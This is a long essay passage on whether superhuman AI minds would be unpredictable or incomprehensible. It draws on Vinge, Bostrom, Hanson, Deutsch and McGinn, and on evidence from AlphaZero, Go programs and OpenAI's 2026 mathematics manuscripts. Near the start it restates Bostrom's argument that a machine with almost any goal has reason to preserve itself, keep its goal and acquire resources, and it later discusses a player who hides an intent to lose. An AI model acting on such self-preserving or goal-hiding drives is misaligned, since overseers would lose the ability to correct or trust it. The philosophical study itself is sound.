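Most of this depends on the builders giving their machine the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would fail only if they made a serious mistake. He later took that possibility much more seriously, and *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about it. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), he argued that we can predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its final goal. Whether a machine's goal is to cure diseases or make park benches, it has reason to stay in existence, keep that goal and acquire resources. But we can't predict from this what it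 would do with the resources.

People could know a superintelligence's goal and still be unable to predict the result. Suppose it set out to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom pointed out that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure.

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting from what no mind can do. In 1982, physicists used only quantum mechanics familiar since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without inventing it. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable. But such limits settle very little of what most people would want to know about their future.

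Bostrom also argued that if we can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, nobody has any reason to try to influence it, since no action can be expected to make it better than another would. So someone who recommends precautions can't also hold that everything afterwards is unforeseeable. The argument doesn't show that the future is predictable, because people might simply be powerless to influence it. Vinge himself recommended precautions in 1993. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that people could set off in more or less harmful ways, though he added that the best way might not be clear.

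Finally, Bostrom distinguished predicting a life from knowing what it feels like. Nobody today can know how the extreme bliss in his pleasure-filled universe would feel. In that sense, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we might still predict much of what they do and even how they think. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the claim that a superhuman life would be unimaginable.

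### Expecting to lose at chess

People already make predictions of this kind about players better than themselves. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Vinge law*, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play just as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky has made the same argument since at least 2008. The name comes from Vinge's advice to novelists, who can't write a realistic character much cleverer than they are. He suggested keeping such characters out of sight, or introducing them after a catastrophe has reduced them to a human level.

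Chess players can even put a number on such a prediction. The standard rating system gives each player a rating, and if the stronger player's is higher by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings, pieces or plans.

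All this assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. Suppose a grandmaster is playing a child, and onlookers think there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants to win and a 30 per cent chance that she means to let the child win. To predict the result, they have to take both goals into account:

chance of a result = sum, over her possible goals, of (chance of the goal × chance of the result if she has that goal)

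A very strong player can win or lose almost at will, so if there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants to win, there is about a 70 per cent chance that she will. The result depends almost entirely on what she wants, whereas a weak player's result depends on skill and luck. If she became ten times stronger, her chance of winning would still be about 70 per cent, so the result would be no easier to predict. Watching the first thirty moves may not help either, because someone who intends to lose at the end can play well until then.

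Chess also has an outcome that both sides recognise. People could confidently predict that a superhuman mind would achieve its goal, but if they couldn't grasp that goal, they would still have no idea what to expect.

The argument therefore supports part of Vinge's claim, since people who can't match a superhuman mind can't foresee all its actions. They can foresee the result only if they know what the mind wants. The argument doesn't show that anything is beyond human understanding, because a player can be surprised by a move and then see the point of it. Researchers can test by experiment how often people manage this with superhuman game programs.

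### Why goldfish don't understand people

Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison's assumption that minds lie on a single scale of intelligence and that each is baffled by anything far enough above it. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. People can, and they have language, in which they can express an enormous range of ideas. Theories of logic and computation also distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express or calculate a huge variety of things, and narrow ones. If human thought is general in this sense, a much more intelligent mind may be hard for us to understand but not impossible.

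The comparison with animals can't show whether Hanson or Vinge is right, because the better mind in it is always human, whether the other is a goldfish, a dog or a chimpanzee. These animals should fail to understand people if the size of the gap prevents understanding, but also if people have crossed a threshold that animals haven't. An animal that could explain a less clever animal but not a cleverer one would help decide between the two explanations, but no such animal exists. The threshold explanation fits the evidence at least as well as Vinge's, though it doesn't rule out a second threshold above us.

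In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) described how he would study superhuman minds. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers already have many concepts for comparing minds, and could use them to imagine many possible kinds. They could then ask when someone might be able to build each kind, and which kinds would compete well against the others. The number of possible interactions would be huge, so Hanson expected predictions to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as they usually do. For Vinge to be right, someone or something would have to create minds that we can't now imagine before the world had got far in building the ones we can, and those unimagined minds would have to be the important ones.

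Vinge's wall hides everything behind it equally, while fog leaves nearby and very large things visible, such as the speed of light or the fact that competitors need resources. So Hanson accepted that much of the future is unforeseeable but denied that any of it would be incomprehensible to humanity as a whole, though he agreed that each individual can handle only so much complexity. He admitted he had been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language and computation abilities", and said that given enough people and enough time, we can understand just about anything important.

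Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, took the opposite view. He thought that if he could understand a mind to any meaningful extent, either it wasn't a superintelligence or he was its equal. This makes the strong claim true by definition, so even a mind that cured every disease wouldn't count as superintelligent if somebody explained how it did so.

### Following every step

Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, gave Leitl a more mathematical reason for optimism. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the instructions and enough time and memory. A patient person with pencil and paper can do everything Turing's machine does. Sullivan concluded that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer", "unless we run out of memory". If a superhuman mind is a program, a person with enough memory could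 in principle run it by hand.

The exception is large. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. Someone who did one every second, without sleeping, would need over 6,000 years per word. Everyone on Earth could do it in about 24 seconds if they could share their results instantly, but none of them would know what the word was about.

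The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside think they are exchanging messages with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle used this to argue that computers don't understand anything either. Many critics answered that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese, though the man doesn't. Even if they are right, a person running a superhuman mind by hand would be in the man's position, following rules without understanding what they produce.

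Understanding a method takes more than being able to carry it out. Most children can do long multiplication before they know why it works. Someone who knows why can tell what would change if we counted in eights instead of tens, or notice the same idea in an algebra problem. That requires holding several parts of the idea in mind together, and psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four separate things at once. People get around this limit by grouping. An experienced chess player sees a king behind three pawns as one thing, and a mathematician can use "continuous function" without thinking through the definition each time.

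Some superhuman ideas might not break up into groups of parts that people could manage. Engineers can understand a Boeing 747 piece by piece because its parts do. But an idea could depend on a thousand parts that each affected all the others, so that nobody could usefully study a few at a time. A person could check every step and agree that the conclusion followed without ever seeing why, while a mind that could hold all thousand parts at once might find the idea obvious.

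The other difficulty is time. Sullivan compared a person studying a superintelligence to an Intel 8086, a computer chip from 1978, trying to crack codes made by a far more advanced chip that changes them every day. The old chip would eventually crack each code, but long after the code had been replaced. Sullivan still counted this as understanding, even though it would be obsolete by the time it came. If superhuman minds produced a year's worth of new ideas every week, and people needed a year to learn each year's worth, people could learn any idea they chose but would never catch up. After a decade, they would be about 510 years behind.

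Turing's result shows that people could reproduce anything a superhuman program does if they had enough time and memory, which they don't. But reproducing something is different from understanding it, so the result doesn't rule out ideas that people can't grasp.

### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most ambitious answer to this problem, because he starts from explanation instead of computation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood, by guessing at explanations and criticising them. A person's memory and speed are limited, but writing and computers can extend both. He says that claiming some things would still be permanently beyond people amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, and he sees no real difference between that and belief in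 the supernatural.

Deutsch concludes that a mind capable of a better kind of thinking than ours cannot exist. He thinks machines could only do the same kind of thinking faster and with more memory. In Vinge's terms, only weak superhumanity is possible. Deutsch also agrees with Popper that nobody can foresee the content of future knowledge. On his view, therefore, we could not predict a future full of AI, but we would always be able to understand it.

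Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural seems too quick, because something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being supernatural, as electricity is for a goldfish. He would answer that a goldfish, unlike a person, can't explain anything. That may well be true, but the dispute is over whether people can explain everything.

His remedy also leaves unclear who would be doing the understanding. A notebook can store a thousand facts, but it doesn't let the reader think about all of them at once. To do that, people might have to enlarge their own minds, and Vinge never denied that this would work. In the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues, he said that people who had augmented themselves might cope easily with the change. Deutsch and Vinge could therefore agree about what such people would understand but disagree about whether "we" had understood it.

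The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the possibility that Deutsch rejects. In a 1989 paper, "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?", he called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and we may be able to grasp properties that a monkey can't. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly argues that rats can learn many mazes, but not one whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because they can't form the concept of a prime.

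McGinn thought that people probably cannot understand whatever connects the brain with consciousness. We know our own consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about brain cells, and we know brains by observing and measuring them, which does not reveal what it is like to taste coffee. He argued that if we form all our concepts in one of these two ways, we may never form the one that connects the brain with consciousness. He believed that the connection is entirely natural and that a different sort of mind might find it simple.

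The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so electrons don't puzzle it. People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, which suggests that they aren't in the monkey's position. This is a good reply to McGinn's example, but it isn't conclusive, because a child can ask why the sky is blue years before she can understand the answer. Dennett's reply is also less reassuring about superhuman minds, whose most important ideas might answer questions that have never occurred to any human.

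Nobody can settle the matter by producing an ungraspable truth, since they would have to grasp at least part of it to recognise it as true. We should therefore expect to have no examples whether Deutsch or McGinn is right. Deutsch can point out that ideas once confined to a genius or two, such as calculus, are now taught to teenagers. Quantum mechanics is a less encouraging example, because physicists have made extremely accurate predictions with it for a century and still disagree about what it implies about the world. Every theory we could cite also came from a human mind, so this history is a poor guide to whether people could learn an idea that no human mind could have produced. McGinn's idea remains only a possibility, and he gave no reason to think that whatever is closed to us would be what matters most about a superhuman mind.

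### A mind with very good intuition

Vinge himself came to doubt that even a strongly superhuman mind would be wholly alien. He wrote in 1998 that, despite his intuition, a "more level-headed view" like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no more intelligent than a person.

Vinge began with the human mind. People are conscious of only a small part of what their brains do, and they depend on the rest to recognise faces, find words and have ideas. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had described the mind as a society of many simpler agents. Vinge imagined a superhuman whose inner society was far more complicated than ours, with something at the top that made decisions based on what the lower agents supplied. The superhuman might seem, to itself and to others, like a person with extraordinarily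 good intuition.

People could presumably talk to such a creature and understand its decisions, though perhaps not how it reached them. The creature might not know either, just as people often can't say how they recognised a friend from behind. Only its inner workings would then be impossible to grasp, and people largely don't understand their own either.

With his replies, Vinge included a scenario he had written for a British science fiction convention in 1996. In it, he wrote that the world after the Singularity is "beyond human knowing" in one sense, because its main inhabitants will be like gods compared with us. He then described that world in some detail, imagining a worldwide network of billions of minds that compete as bacteria and companies do. Bacteria pass genes to one another, even across species, so a useful gene can survive when the bacterium that first had it is outcompeted.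 Companies merge, divide and fail, and most of what their employees know survives. The minds in Vinge's network would join into enormous minds to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps only human-sized.

Vinge called this scenario one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding a "[sic]" and a smile, so he evidently saw the irony of describing something unknowable. Readers can follow the description fairly easily, and even criticise it. Imagining being one of those minds, with no lasting boundary between oneself and the others, is much harder. Vinge wrote that this world would be frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, which most of us take for granted. The scenario is therefore good evidence that such a life is unimaginable, but it hardly supports the claim that people can know nothing about it.

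### Whether "unknowable" ends inquiry

Some of Vinge's critics worried less that the strong claim was false than that people would stop thinking once they accepted it. Sandberg complained that many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson said the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people. He said Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the subject, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

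Vinge didn't quite do that, but he replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans in spite of his intuition. He said it was fun, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death." He had also invented a fictional universe in which the possible level of intelligence varies by region of the galaxy, so that he could try out different possibilities in his novels. His answer is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because speculation can only save lives if some guesses about superhuman minds are better than others and people can tell which.

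The opposite danger is that people will mistake elaborate speculation for knowledge. In July 1998, in another message headed *Re: The Singularity*, one participant answered someone who thought that today's banking experts already know things relevant to banking after the Singularity. The participant replied that people can build enormous, intricate philosophical structures, and that human insight had in the past led to widely shared belief systems such as communism and Freudian psychology. The warning is fair, but it seems a better reason to state assumptions clearly than to stop speculating.

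Hanson eventually did so in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book of about 400 pages on a society of "ems", short for brain emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan, that behaves as that person would. Hanson applied standard results from economics, physics, psychology and other fields to ask how ems would live. He concluded that most would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and would work most of the time for wages barely above the cost of running them. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy might double every month or so.

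Hanson's predictions depend on several assumptions. He assumed that ems would arrive before other kinds of AI became as capable as people. He also assumed that engineers would be able to copy ems and speed them up but would not understand them well enough to redesign them, so ems would still have recognisably human minds. Finally, he assumed that governments or other institutions would allow enough copying and competition to push wages down. If a different kind of AI reached human level first, which seems much more likely in 2026 than it did in 2016, most of what the book describes would not happen.

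These assumptions also exclude the minds that Vinge said people couldn't know. In the 1998 debate, Vinge had said that copying people into computers, in its most conservative form, gives only weak superhumanity. The copies would run faster but "would not become much greater within themselves". The book is good evidence that people can analyse a strange and very fast society of human-like minds in detail, though nobody can check the results. It says little about minds of a better kind. Hanson thought the age of ems might last only a year or two, though it would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em. He had much less to say about what would come afterwards.

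## What people have been able to learn from systems that outperform them

Nobody can check Hanson's account of a society of ems, but in a few fields people already work with programs that outperform every human. Researchers can therefore test whether people can learn ideas they could never have found themselves. So far the evidence comes from chess, Go and, since the second half of 2026, mathematics.

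### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and became far better than any human. Because it never studied a human game, it may use ideas that no human player has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*.

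AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, v, that gives every position a score: multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. To find a concept, they took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then searched for a v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that satisfied

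v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

at each step along the two lines. A concept found this way scores high when AlphaZero's plan is going well and lower when the alternative is played.

This search produces many candidate concepts, most of which would be no use to a human player. New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025) quotes the researchers' aim of finding "novel yet teachable concepts", and they tested for both qualities. To test for novelty, they compared the patterns in AlphaZero's own games with those in games between strong human players, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns accounted for it better. To test for teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play the relevant moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept if that version then found the right moves in other positions of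 the same kind.

Four grandmasters took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. They solved puzzles based on several concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
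| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each player got only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain is one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to unusual puzzles. After the lessons, the four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, still missed slightly more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

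The experiment is still fairly good evidence that people can learn some superhuman chess ideas. It can't show how many, because the researchers discarded the concepts that their student program failed to learn, which might be anywhere from easy to impossible for a person. It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They saw examples of each concept, with no names or explanations, and a player may get better at finding such moves without being able to say what they have in common.

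### Seventy years of Go moves

The evidence from Go covers far more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

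By this measure, professional play changed little for decades, then improved markedly after programs overtook the best humans in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition and explore. The cause remains uncertain because nobody assigned some professionals to study with AI and others to study without it.

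The timing supports their explanation. In a 2023 essay on Shin's research, the writer Henrik Karlsson pointed out that the improvement began about 18 months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. By then players could use Leela Zero, a free program, with tools that showed the alternative moves it evaluated and how it rated them. Professionals evidently learned more from examining a superhuman program's analysis than from watching one win. Karlsson also reported that only about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from the programs. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's, which suggests that players had learned something more general than a list of good moves.

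The best Go programs still beat every professional, so learning from them has not brought people up to their level. But the programs have weaknesses that people can learn to exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly surrounding one of its groups while distracting it elsewhere. Another program had discovered this weakness, but Pelrine understood it well enough to exploit it without a computer's help.

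### Checking a proof and understanding it

In a game, the result shows whether a strange move was good. Mathematicians have to rely on a proof, and a proof can convince people without giving them much idea why the theorem is true.

Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match (the four-colour theorem). If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that an even smaller map would also need five colours. That is a contradiction, so no map needs five. The computer took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could have checked all its work by hand.

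In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Before, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning go through it from beginning to end. This one depended partly on trusting a machine, which made it more like an experimental result. Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician named Simon, who at first proves his results in the usual way. Later Simon announces that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself, and in time "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought people had better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians had to trust Simon, but that both were appealing to an authority.

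The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check that it is a proof, and doesn't affect whether it is one. Later work on the theorem favours Teller's view about certainty. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a small, well-tested program had checked every step, and hardly anyone now doubts the result. But mathematicians still have no short argument that shows why four colours are enough. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the unease about Appel and Haken's proof came from people's wish to understand the result as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubt.

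The four-colour proof is a mild case, because people devised its strategy and can explain any single arrangement. There is just too much of it for one person to grasp, as with a Boeing 747. A proof would be more worrying if nobody understood its strategy either.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced many new results, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and each result took on average as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

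Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) counts 300 out of 719 with a formalised main result, about 42 per cent. The total is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts.

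A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the rules of mathematics. Someone still has to check that this statement expresses the original problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. The most celebrated result, which is among the easier ones to check, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on one line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver that becomes ever narrower, and the new proof excludes them wherever the real part is above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake in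 translation.

The proof in the Lean code may also differ from the one in the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. If he is right, the verified proof exists only as code, and mathematicians who study the paper are trying to understand an argument that nobody has verified.

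The results therefore differ a good deal in how far anyone has confirmed them:

| Result | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | Lean proof, which a separate check has replicated |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Lean proof, but apparently of a different argument from the paper's |
| No general method for deciding whether an equation has a solution in fractions | Depends on two other unconfirmed results in the same release |
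| Three withdrawn manuscripts | No Lean proof; sign error |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics (claimed on 26 October) | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof, and expects some of those to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them notable and only one verified in Lean. He expects acceptance to take time.

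### Whether anyone understands them

By November, the Hindustan Times was describing the papers AI companies had released as "almost impenetrable to human minds". This seems to support Vinge's strong claim that people could not grasp what superhuman minds produce. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that one of her colleagues couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

Bad writing could explain much of this, because a badly written proof can be hard to follow even when its idea is ordinary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. OpenAI itself describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

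Mathematicians have also had only a few weeks to study the 199-page machine proof. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture ran to about seventy pages, and experts needed about three years to be sure of it. Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2012 that most specialists still don't accept, partly because they can't follow it. Since human work can remain obscure for years, the confusion over the machine proof so far is very weak evidence of anything beyond human understanding.

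The ideas people have recognised in these systems' results have often been human ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta paper's main contribution is making two existing methods compatible, and that another paper has already built on the result. OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent human papers without properly citing them.

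This suggests that the system is much better than people at finding which known ideas fit together, and it should be possible to teach these combinations. But experts will recognise the familiar parts first. An unfamiliar idea would take longer to identify, and at first it would be hard to distinguish from a familiar idea that was badly explained.

The model may have generated some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain problems in the collection, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, the model can already generate questions that had not occurred to its makers, though mathematicians could understand the questions once they saw them.

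Even if every proof can be taught, reading them all will take a long time. Henry Wilton estimates that the dozen or so problems he cares about will take months, so a month per manuscript is a plausible rate for a specialist. At that rate, the whole collection would take sixty years of work. The model needed the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro for its 372 groups of results, not counting failed attempts, so people would fall further behind with each release.

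Checking proofs may not have the same problem. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to translate proofs into formal language was changing mathematics. As that ability improves, computers could verify most new results soon after they appear, and the number of theorems that people know to be true but don't understand would grow quickly. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI called publication the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work and connect it with existing knowledge. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already warned in an open letter that AI companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the subject's purpose.

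### Fields with a clear score

Chess, Go and mathematics are unusually good fields for learning from a superior system because the rules are fixed and public, and learners can find out whether they have got something right. A grandmaster who has misunderstood AlphaZero's idea will choose the wrong move, and a mathematician who has misunderstood a proof will eventually write a step that the proof checker Lean rejects. In economic policy, a superhuman adviser's plan might take twenty years to succeed or fail, and people would still argue about the reason. There would also be no program like Lean to confirm that the advice was sound for people who couldn't follow it.

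These systems are also superhuman in only part of what people do. AlphaZero can't explain a move in words or pursue any goal except winning. OpenAI's model solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but its 372 groups of results come from about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine out of ten. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would show much more clearly where the model is stronger than people. None of these systems resembles the mind Vinge imagined, which would surpass people in general ability and have goals they might not be able to understand.

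The evidence counts against the simplest version of the goldfish comparison, since people have learned things from systems that easily beat them, while a goldfish never learns anything about pet shops. But it can't confirm Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be understood, because the concepts the grandmasters learned had passed a test for being teachable, and the mathematical ideas that people recognised were the ones closest to their own.

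### Crumbs from the table

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined where this might lead in a one-page story, "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in June 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research by humans for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose parents had them genetically altered as embryos, now do the best science. They share results directly from mind to mind, and ordinary people get only simplified translations. Some human scientists have given up. Others interpret the translations, take apart metahuman inventions to see how they work, or observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

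All three activities have counterparts in 2026. Mathematicians are interpreting OpenAI's manuscripts, and Schut and colleagues analyzed AlphaZero's network to find its concepts. The mathematicians who suspect that OpenAI's model poses some of its own problems are judging from outside, by what the company has released. But Chiang's scientists can't look inside a metahuman's brain as researchers can look inside a neural network, and they have no equivalent of Lean to confirm a result they don't understand. OpenAI's manuscripts are also written in the language of human mathematics, though sometimes badly.

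The mathematicians of 2026 may be worse off in another respect. The metahumans understand their own science, so they could in principle explain it. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's model understands its proofs in any similar sense, and the company has released abridged summaries of its reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups.

Chiang's editorial argues that human research is still worth doing. The treatment that produces metahumans works only on embryos. Metahumans might never think to look for one that would let ordinary adults catch up gradually, but human scientists have an obvious reason to. Vinge's hope for a soft takeoff also depended on people raising their own intelligence.
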